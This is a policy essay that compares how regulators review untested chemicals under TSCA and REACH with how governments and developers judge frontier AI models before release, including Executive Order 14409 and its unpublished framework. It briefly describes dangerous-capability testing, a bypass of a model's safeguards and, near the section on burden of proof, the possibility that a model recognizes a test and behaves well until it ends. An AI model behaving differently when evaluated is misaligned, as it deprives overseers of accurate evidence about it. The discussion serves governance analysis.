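# What new-chemical hazard review can teach about deciding when an AI model is dangerous

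## How new chemicals and new AI models are judged before release

In new-chemical review, a government examines an industrial chemical before companies put it into general use. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. In the European Union, companies register their substances under a regulation called REACH, in force since 2007. Reviewers in both places usually have far less toxicity data than they would like, so over the decades they have developed routines for deciding with incomplete data. They reason from similar chemicals, make someone responsible for supplying what is missing, and order more tests when certain conditions arise.

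Developers and governments now have to judge how dangerous a new AI model is before the public gets it, often within weeks and with tests that cover only part of what it can do. The most capable models can find and exploit flaws in software, and some may be able to help a person make a biological weapon. As with new chemicals, developers and governments have to predict harm from incomplete evidence. Chemical regulators have been making such predictions for about fifty years, and anyone can study their successes and failures.

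### Hazard, dose and exposure

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, dose-response and exposure, which people run together in everyday speech. Hazard is the harm a substance could do, however likely or unlikely that harm is. For caffeine, it includes seizures and a disturbed heart rhythm. The dose-response relationship is how the harm grows with the amount taken. The US Food and Drug Administration considers 400 milligrams of caffeine a day, roughly two or three 12-ounce cups of coffee, generally safe for healthy adults, and estimates that toxic effects such as seizures can appear at around 1,200 milligrams taken quickly. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people. A coffee drinker takes in a modest amount over a morning, while less than half a teaspoon of pure caffeine powder contains 1,200 milligrams.

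Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given both hazard and exposure. Coffee and caffeine powder contain the same molecule, so they share a hazard, but the powder is much riskier because a small measuring error can produce a dangerous dose.

US regulators take much of this vocabulary from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 National Research Council report that divided risk assessment into four steps. In hazard identification, scientists decide whether a substance can cause a particular harm, such as cancer. In dose-response assessment, they estimate how the harm varies with dose, which usually means extrapolating from high doses in animals to low doses in people. In exposure assessment, they estimate who comes into contact with the substance, how much of it and for how long. In risk characterization, they combine the other three steps to estimate how likely the harm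 is in a given population, and they describe the uncertainties.

The committee also distinguished assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, which it called risk management. Whether to ban a solvent, require a warning label or leave it alone depends on costs, feasibility and values as well as toxicology, and the committee did not want those other considerations to influence the scientific estimate. It did not recommend separate organizations for the two jobs, because it thought the main problem was how little anyone knew about most hazards, which reorganizing would not fix.

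Where data are missing, an assessor has to assume, for instance, that a chemical that causes tumours in rats may also cause them in people. The committee saw that such choices are partly policy, so it wanted agencies to set out their standard assumptions in guidelines in advance, and to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate.

### What the law asks of a new chemical

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical in the United States must file a premanufacture notice with EPA at least 90 days beforehand. The notice sets out the chemical's identity, intended uses, expected volume and likely exposure of workers and the environment, along with any health and safety data the company already has. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) does not generally require the company to run new tests first. EPA's *Assessing Risk*, a web page from before Congress overhauled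 the law in 2016, reports that fewer than half of the notices included toxicological data. Since the overhaul, EPA has had to make an explicit finding on every new chemical, and it often imposes conditions by order, but the law still does not require a minimum set of tests for every notice.

REACH puts more of the work on the company. Anyone who makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before marketing it, and the registration must include safety data. The amount of data required depends on the yearly volume, in bands that begin at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The lowest band does not require long-term animal studies, so a European registration can also leave large gaps.

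The gaps persist because good toxicity data are expensive and slow to produce. A standard rodent cancer study doses animals of one species for up to two years. It uses three dose levels and an untreated control group, each with at least fifty males and fifty females, so testing for one kind of harm takes at least 400 animals. From design to final report, such a study takes several years and costs millions of dollars. Testing for damage to fertility, to the developing fetus or to fish requires separate studies. EPA's inventory lists more than 86,000 substances, roughly half of them in active commerce, and companies add to it every year. A company at the premanufacture stage often does not know whether its product will sell, so it has little reason to spend millions on testing. Pressure to use fewer animals is also strong, and REACH permits new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort.

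EPA's scientists fill much of the gap by predicting a new chemical's toxicity from existing test results for substances of similar structure. Each tested substance is called an analog, and the inference is called read-across. When the available information does not support a prediction, EPA can require data from the company. EPA also publishes *Chemical Categories*, which describes the information it often wants for commonly submitted types of chemical, so companies know roughly what to expect before they file.

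### What testers look for in an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text and other data, then refines it with further training. No one specifies all of its abilities in advance. For example, a model that learns to program may also learn to break into computers, and developers have to test each new model to find out how well it can do this.

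A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. For cyberattacks, the test can be fairly direct. Testers give the model a target system with known flaws, on an isolated network, and record whether it gets in, how far it goes and how much human help it needs. For biological weapons, testers use proxies because they can't let a model assist with a real weapon. These proxies are questions written by specialists, or trials in which one group of novices plans a laboratory task with the model's help and another group plans it without the model. Testers use the difference between the groups' results to estimate how much the model adds.

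Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. More attempts, better instructions or access to software tools can turn a failure into a success. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that frontier systems "do not have fixed capability ceilings", and that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent cyber tool inside an automated pipeline connected to real infrastructure. Breaking into a test system therefore shows that a model can do so, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

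In the 1983 report's terms, this kind of evaluation is mostly hazard identification. Exposure depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts.

The US government's civilian body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and evaluates models before deployment under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) listed Google, Microsoft and xAI among its partners in May 2026, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements date from 2024. The center's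 evaluations are unclassified, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, they focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

After a model is tested, someone still has to determine what happens to it. In the United States, developers make most of these determinations themselves, under safety policies that California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish. A developer typically sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which stronger measures apply. A model that crosses the threshold may need extra safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with attacks. The developer may restrict access to vetted customers or decide not to release the model.

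In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) argues that a government review should end in one of five outcomes, with written reasons in every case: permission to proceed, permission with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length while more evidence comes in, or a restriction under a named legal authority. Most of these outcomes would be familiar to a chemical regulator.

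### Executive Order 14409

In early May 2026 the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting new AI models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which drew on *New York Times* reporting, some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block their release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, is close to what those officials wanted. It remains the nearest US counterpart to a premarket determination on a chemical.

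Much of the order concerns cyber defence, including a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. Section 3, which covers the release of models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

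One is a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and others. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* gives the example of being able to discover or exploit software vulnerabilities at scale. The benchmark does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

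The other is a voluntary framework for developers, who can use it to ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organizations that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the model goes to the trusted partners, so the general public may wait longer. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as a period before release.

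Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer may therefore decline to participate, and the order contains no penalty for declining and no power to stop a release. It also doesn't require any particular safeguard or restriction for a model that scores high. A company that files a premanufacture notice gets a decision at the end of the review, whereas a developer that submits a model under the order gets a designation, and the order does not specify what follows beyond early access.

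Ten days after the signing, the government showed it had other means of stopping a model. The fullest public account comes from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), on June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on export-control powers it had not previously used to control access to a model. Mythos 5 came back first for undisclosed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls entirely on June 30. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organizations have approved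 access, and no one has published the criteria for joining them.

These episodes suggest that cooperation under the order is less voluntary than the word implies. The order does not require developers to cooperate, but they know that the same government can invoke export controls at very short notice.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios on August 3 that the framework was complete by the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day and did not plan to release it to anyone else (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The companies could not scan or photograph the document, and sources told Axios that the companies were essentially relying on memory (*Trump AI framework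 lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The same sources said the final text had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people at those briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It excludes open models, which in chemical-review terms are the products with the widest possible exposure. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies would take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to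 the ones they mean to release, which is sensible because tests on an early version can miss abilities that later training adds.

The government has said little about why it keeps all this private. The order classifies the benchmarking process, for an obvious reason. Developers could train for a published cyber test, and adversaries could learn from it where the government draws the line. Protect Democracy argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method, not the framework. The White House official who spoke to Axios did not claim that the framework was classified, but said that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the White House did not answer when the publication asked for its reasons.

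De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret but points to export controls as a precedent for publishing the rest. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without seeing the tests. Chemical makers can use EPA's *Chemical Categories* in a similar way.

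Another criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside body able to catch errors. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, a review of at most 30 days leaves little time for an extra assessor.

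EPA has the same double role, since it writes its own assessment methods and then applies them to the notices it receives. But EPA publishes its methods, and a company or an environmental group can challenge its orders and rules in court. TSCA allows secrecy mainly to protect companies' business information. Under Executive Order 14409, the test itself is secret, and the consultation the order requires takes place entirely inside the government. The federation's complaint is therefore stronger than it would be against an agency that worked openly.

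Firms that were not at the August briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about, people in the industry told Semafor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand sent a letter questioning the government's opaque standards for judging a model's security risk, which her office announced in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). According to MeriTalk, they asked the administration to work with Congress to put "a public, durable, and technically grounded framework" into law. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from left and right have called for the White House framework to be published.

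Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early October two Democratic senators sent a letter asking what influence industry had had on the document, as first reported by Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, wrote that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it.

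The civilian testing center has become less independent over the same months. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center has since announced an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, so the pause was not total. The White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to an Associated Press report that PBS News carried on November 8, 2026, as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

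## The case for making the producer supply the safety data first

Under TSCA, a company can file a notice for a chemical that nobody has tested for toxicity, and under Executive Order 14409, a developer can release a model that no government official has seen. Supporters of a stricter approach would bar a company from selling a new product until it had produced evidence about the product's safety. The EU wrote this rule into REACH, and several proposals would apply something like it to frontier AI.

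The argument for the rule is largely about incentives. A manufacturer knows what is in its product, how it is made and who buys it. It also expects to profit from the product, so it has a reason to pay for tests and can usually afford them. But if the law lets it sell without data, it is better off not testing. Tests cost money and may reveal a hazard that the company might then have to report, while a regulator without data has little basis for objecting. If missing data block the sale, the company loses money until it supplies them. Without such a rule, workers and customers bear the risk of using an untested product, generally without knowing it.

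*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, illustrates the point with a 1937 case. The S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The American Medical Association ran the first toxicity test only after doctors reported deaths. Massengill had the formula and a laboratory, but no law required it to test for toxicity. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

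### How "no data, no market" works

Article 5 of REACH, headed *No data, no market* (2006), forbids companies to make a substance in the EU or put it on the market there until they have registered it, where the regulation requires registration. To register a substance, a company assembles a dossier for the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) that describes the substance, its uses and how to handle it safely, and summarizes studies of its effects on people and the environment. Companies in higher tonnage bands must supply more studies, and those at ten tonnes a year or more must also write a chemical safety report.

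Companies that register the same substance have to share data from tests on vertebrates, so that no one repeats the tests. They submit most of the hazard data jointly and divide the cost.

A company does not have to run every study on the list. It may use an alternative method, rely on data from a similar substance (read-across), or argue that a study is unnecessary. REACH calls these departures adaptations. For the costliest animal studies, which apply from 100 tonnes a year, the company submits a testing proposal and waits for ECHA's decision before starting. It can sell the substance in the meantime, so the rule itself allows some sales before all the data exist.

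ECHA then carries out a completeness check, normally within three weeks, to confirm that the dossier contains every required element and that the company has paid the fee. REACH expressly excludes any judgement at this stage of whether the data or the justifications are good enough. If an element is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it and rejects the registration if the company fails to do so. If ECHA raises no objection, the company may start production or import.

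ECHA registers a substance without making an official finding on whether it is safe. EPA must make a finding on every new chemical, although it receives far less data than ECHA.

ECHA's scientists assess the content of a dossier only if they select it for a compliance check. REACH originally required them to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, which ECHA and the European Commission drew up in 2019, proposed raising the minimum to 20%, and the Commission changed the law accordingly in 2020. When the scientists find a gap, ECHA drafts a decision requesting the missing information. The company can comment on the draft, and if member states propose amendments, a committee discusses it. The final decision sets a deadline for the company to supply the information.

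The company can usually keep selling throughout. In a statement reposted by the news service Chemycal, ECHA acknowledged that it has no legal mandate to revoke market access because of a compliance check. National authorities have to enforce its decisions, and national law sets the penalties. ChemistryViews' *Improvement of REACH Registration Dossiers* reports that the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, wants ECHA to recheck deficient dossiers for completeness and revoke registrations where necessary.

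### What auditors found in the dossiers

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency have twice examined large numbers of dossiers independently of ECHA. In the first audit, whose method is described in ECHA (2015), reviewers spent five months manually checking 1,932 dossiers from 2010, the year of the first registration deadline. They looked at seven endpoints, which are the properties that toxicity and environmental studies measure, such as effects on reproduction. They classed the information as compliant, non-compliant or, if they could not reach a conclusion, "complex". The German Environment Agency reported that, of 1,814 dossiers on commercially important chemicals, 58% failed at least one of the seven requirements and 27% failed two or more.

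The second audit covered more than 3,800 dossiers for substances that companies made or imported in volumes of at least 100 tonnes a year. BfR (2018) published these interim results, which are averages over the endpoints:

| Yearly volume | Compliant | Non-compliant | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 31% | 32% | about 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 44% | 19% | about 37% |

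People often misreport these figures. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH data compliance needs improvement* (2019), for example, presents the 31% as the share of high-volume chemicals with compliant registrations, and ECHA's action plan contains a similar error. The 31% is an average across endpoints. A dossier has to meet every requirement, so the share that passed on all the endpoints was probably lower. In more than a third of cases, recorded as "no conclusion", specialists with the dossier in front of them could not tell whether the company had met its obligations. A later report on the 100-to-1,000-tonne band gave a lower undecided share of 31%, with 24% non-compliant, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

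ECHA's own checks found deficiencies even more often. In 2014, 172 of 283 completed checks led to a draft request for more information (CHEManager, *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014*). There were 168 requests from 183 checks in 2016 (Citeline, *ECHA Report*, 2017) and 208 from 214 in 2025 (Product Safety Letter, *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025*, 2026). ECHA deliberately selects dossiers that look deficient, so a high rate may only mean that it selects well, and the increase does not show that dossiers are getting worse. The German audits are a better guide to registrations as a whole.

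When a dossier is non-compliant, the information the company supplied isn't enough to rule out certain harms. The "no data, no market" rule was supposed to prevent that situation, even though a non-compliant dossier doesn't show that the chemical is dangerous.

ECHA's action plan traces much of the trouble to adaptations. Companies submitted many more adaptations and far fewer testing proposals than expected when the EU drafted REACH. The plan attributes this partly to late changes in the law that strengthened protections against animal testing, and it describes the adaptations as "very often lacking solid scientific justification". In the second German audit, companies departed from the standard tests for about 70% of the information assessed. Once a substance was on the market, companies had little incentive to improve its dossier.

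So the incentive argument is only partly right. A company that can't sell without a dossier will produce one, but if nobody reads it before the sale, the cheapest way to fill a gap is to write a paragraph explaining why a test was unnecessary.

When ECHA asks for data, companies mostly provide them. In ECHA's own tally for roughly the first ten years, which BfR published in *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH*, 1,235 of 1,442 concluded evaluations, or about 86%, ended with compliant information. In 2025 ECHA judged 70% of 241 replies sufficient and referred the rest to national enforcement. REACH also compares well with the system it replaced, in which public authorities had to assess older chemicals themselves. From 1993 onward, those authorities put 141 substances on their priority lists. Under REACH, companies had registered 16,500 substances in full by the end of 2018. Many of those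 registrations have gaps in their data, but ECHA now has something to check and a company to ask for what is missing.

### The abandoned revision

In October 2020 the European Commission announced a revision of REACH, partly to improve compliance, but it repeatedly postponed the proposal. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's drafts, rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue a proposal, saying companies needed legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

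Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society. The Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes, and may do so to require more data in the lowest tonnage bands.

Many imported substances are not registered. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for a ministers' meeting in June, cites 2,603 inspections in 29 countries, which found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. These substances were sold without safety data. ECHA's latest five-year report, which covers 2021 to 2025, found some improvement in the quality of dossiers, according to the EU Transition Pathways platform. But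 SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that the report still lists data quality and late updates among the main problems.

### Approval before release for AI models

The AI proposals are stricter than REACH in one respect, because they would have someone judge the evidence before release. *Certified Safe* calls for approval regulation, under which a company can't market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The scheme is partly based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The researchers Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubt that approval regulation would suit AI.

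The proposed scheme would apply to any model whose planned training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a high threshold. Before training began, the developer would need authorization, which would require describing the model, setting out a timeline, estimating how the model's capabilities would progress and showing that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that met every requirement would receive a "deployment card" listing the conditions of its release and the precautions to follow afterwards.

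The scheme would begin before training partly to guard against theft, since a finished model can be stolen before it is released. *Certified Safe* also argues that the scheme would be manageable, because few companies can afford to train such models and they all do it in much the same way. The regulator would learn things that only the developer now knows.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges five difficulties, two of which bear directly on the comparison with chemicals. The first is writing a complete and specific list of what makes a model ready for release, and the second is devising reliable experiments for each item. Chemical regulators settled most of this long ago, including the number of rats in a cancer study. The other three difficulties are developers who use an unapproved model internally, a compute threshold that may cover harmless models, and the burden on American companies.

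Aircraft certification has also gone wrong because the producer knew more than the regulator. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two crashes of that aircraft had killed 346 people. A rule requiring producers to supply the evidence needs penalties for withholding it and a regulator with enough expertise to notice when evidence is missing.

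In *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting. Developers can leave the current voluntary arrangements at any time, and Sexton considers the $15 million budget of the government's civilian testing center too small for systematic work. Sexton's main example of what happens without mandatory vetting is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June. By this account, another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, received no suspension order. Under a statutory process, a developer would at least know what it had to show and to whom.

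Sexton wants every frontier model independently evaluated on the question "Is this model safe to release?", and a model that fails would stay off the market. Decisions to block a release would be temporary and reversible where possible, and evaluations would continue after release. Sexton cites the US vetting of cars, medicines and nuclear technology as precedents. Cars are a poor fit because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards and no agency approves a car before it goes on sale, which is closer to REACH registration than to drug approval.

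The testing center could make the decision, with a budget of at least $100 million a year. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors paid by the developers, as the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, proposes. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. REACH has the same gap between receiving a dossier and judging it, and the German audits show that inadequate dossiers can accumulate there. Sexton also worries that auditors who depend on developers for their fees could approve models without real scrutiny.

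The evaluators would do much of the testing under either route, so Sexton's plan is clearer about who makes the decision on a model than about who has to supply the data.

### Proof or evidence

Some AI safety advocates want developers to bear the burden of proof. The developer would have to show that its model is safe, and a government body, or one the government approves, would review the case. These advocates object to the habit of treating a model as safe when outside testers find no signs of danger. Test results depend heavily on how well the testers draw out a model's capabilities, so a model could pass just because they were short of time.

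Critics reply that nobody knows what proof of a model's safety would look like. A company that has to test whether a chemical causes cancer can commission the standard study. No comparable set of results would establish that a general-purpose model can't help someone do serious harm, and the critics doubt that any existing system could pass. On this view, demanding proof amounts to banning AI development, and people who want a ban should argue for one openly. Some also worry that very strict rules would hold back a careful developer and let a reckless one get ahead.

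The usual answer is that the developer's duty is to produce evidence, not proof. A developer would report how much effort it had put into red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what they had found. It could also argue from the way it trained the model. Sexton takes a similarly modest view of vetting, calling a judgement that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact". This answer does not satisfy advocates who want safety shown beyond reasonable doubt, for example through a nearly complete understanding of how a model reaches its decisions. Nobody can supply that yet, and these advocates would have developers wait until somebody can.

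Chemical law supports the more modest version. REACH requires particular studies, mostly by prescribed methods, and a company can tell when it has done them. It has never required a company to prove a substance harmless. An AI developer's statement that it searched hard and found nothing is much weaker evidence if the developer chooses how hard to search. The developer then has about as much room to do what is convenient as companies have when they use adaptations in European dossiers.

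A fixed list of tests would give developers less discretion, but an AI model, unlike a chemical, may be able to recognize a test and behave well until it ends. If the law treated passing those tests as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to look for deception that the tests miss. Some supporters of making producers supply the safety data therefore want regulators to accept, alongside test results, evidence about how a developer trained its model.

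## The case for deciding on incomplete evidence and attaching conditions

If regulators insisted on full evidence before any sale, customers could wait years for a product that turned out to be harmless. Many people would rather the regulator decide on the available evidence, allow the product under limits that keep exposure low, and relax or tighten those limits as results come in. EPA treats most new chemicals this way, and AI developers have begun to do something similar with their own models.

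The number of new chemicals and the cost of testing them are a large part of the argument. Before 2016, EPA decided on more than 700 premanufacture notices a year (Bergeson and Engler, 2026, *TSCA Chemical Safety*). A standard rodent cancer study for each chemical would have used about 280,000 animals a year and cost well over a billion dollars. Much of that effort would have gone into substances that are harmless or that nobody buys. Limits on use cost less and take effect sooner. If a chemical stays inside closed equipment and its waste is incinerated, few people come into contact with it, and the company can run the expensive studies later, when sales can pay for them.

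Delay can also make people less safe. More than 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the US system began, and companies could keep selling them without a review. A new chemical often competes with one of these, so delaying it for years of testing leaves customers with the older substance, which may be more hazardous. Similarly, if a developer withholds an AI model that is good at finding software flaws from everyone, the flaws it could have found can remain unfixed until an attacker finds them another way.

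### How EPA reviews a notice

A premanufacture notice is mostly a description of what the company plans to do. According to EPA's draft guide for companies (EPA, 2017), it includes the chemical's impurities, the largest volume the company expects to make in any twelve months of the first three years, and the share of that volume going to each use. The company also supplies a process diagram showing where the substance escapes, and estimates how many workers will handle it and for how long. It must attach any test data that it, its parent, or its affiliates possess, and describe any other data it could reasonably find.

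Congress left testing to EPA's judgement in each case, so a company must submit particular test results with its notice only if a separate rule, order or agreement already requires them. Companies still have a reason to submit more than the minimum, because EPA typically makes conservative assumptions where a notice lacks detail, and these can lead to stricter limits. Companies often ask EPA to suspend the review while they look for better information.

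Section 5 of TSCA (15 U.S.C. § 2604) gives EPA 90 days to review a new chemical, which it can extend by up to 90 more if it publishes a good reason. If EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay, but it still has to decide, and the company still has to wait. Reviews now average about 500 days, according to Bergeson and Engler.

EPA's chemists begin by checking the substance's identity and properties. Specialists then estimate its toxicity and what will happen to it in the environment, largely from test results on analogs. Engineers estimate how much will escape from each site and how much workers will breathe in or get on their skin, while other staff estimate exposure for consumers and people living nearby. EPA calculates risk from these hazard and exposure estimates, and its staff make a first recommendation at a "focus meeting."

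The company then hears about any concerns. According to EPA's *Premanufacture Notices (PMNs) and Significant New Use Notices (SNUNs) Table*, companies often respond by supplying more information, offering to run tests or amending the notice. For example, a company that planned to discharge waste into a river might agree to burn it instead, which would lower the estimate of exposure.

The review ends in one of five findings, which EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* sets out together with their consequences:

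| Finding under section 5(a)(3) | What EPA must do |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Act under section 5(f) to protect against the risk, by an order or by a proposed rule that takes effect at once |
| The available information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation | Issue an order under section 5(e) that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk |
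| Without sufficient information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Issue an order under section 5(e), as above |
| The company will make the chemical in substantial quantities, and substantial amounts may enter the environment or reach people | Issue an order under section 5(e), as above |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Tell the company, which may start at once, and publish the finding |

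EPA can therefore issue an order solely because it lacks the information to make a reasoned evaluation of a chemical. It does not have to show that the chemical is toxic, or even that it might be. It can also act on exposure alone when a company plans to make a large amount of a chemical. EPA cannot consider costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. An order under section 5(e) can require tests but does not have to, and in most cases the company can start production while the tests are still running.

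### What changed in 2016

Under the original law, a company that had filed its notice could start production when the review period ended, unless EPA had stepped in. EPA could issue an order but was not required to. Hathaway, Rawson and colleagues explain in *Regulation of Chemical Substances Under TSCA §5(e) Consent Orders* that EPA also needed two findings to issue an order, where one is now enough. It had to determine that the information was insufficient, and also that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or would involve large quantities and substantial exposure. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called this a Catch-22 because EPA had to know a good deal about a chemical before it could demand data on it.

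Before the 2016 amendments, EPA reviewed new chemicals, but if it ran out of time or staff, the chemical went ahead. Since then, a company has had to wait until EPA makes a finding and takes whatever action the finding requires. This change raised the share of new chemicals that EPA restricts from about 24% before 2016 to 85% since, according to Bergeson and Engler.

Bergeson and Engler, whose firm advises chemical companies, see the higher figure as a sign that EPA is too restrictive. They write that EPA now restricts every new chemical it does not class as low-hazard, however much data the company has supplied. If they are right, this weakens the case for conditions in one respect, because a company that expects limits whatever it submits has less reason to pay for tests. But the law requires EPA to act when information is missing, and most notices arrive with little information, so one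 would expect a figure of roughly 85%, and it is weak evidence of how dangerous the chemicals are.

### An order in practice

Most section 5(e) orders are consent orders, which EPA negotiates with the company. One of the best documented is EPA's 2009 order to DuPont for two chemicals now known as GenX. They belong to the PFAS, a large family of fluorine-based compounds that break down extremely slowly. DuPont wanted to use them to help make polymers, and EPA expected them to replace PFOA, an older PFAS that had turned up in wildlife and human blood.

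DuPont had done far more testing than the law required. EPA's *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order* lists a couple of dozen studies, but the animals in the longest toxicity study received the chemical for only 28 days, and no study covered cancer or other long-term effects. EPA's reviewer and the investigators who ran the 28-day study also interpreted its results differently. The investigators put the highest dose without adverse effects in male rats at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They regarded the blood and liver changes they saw as adaptive and within the normal range for their laboratory. EPA's reviewer looked at the same changes and put the figure at 0.3 milligrams, a hundred times lower.

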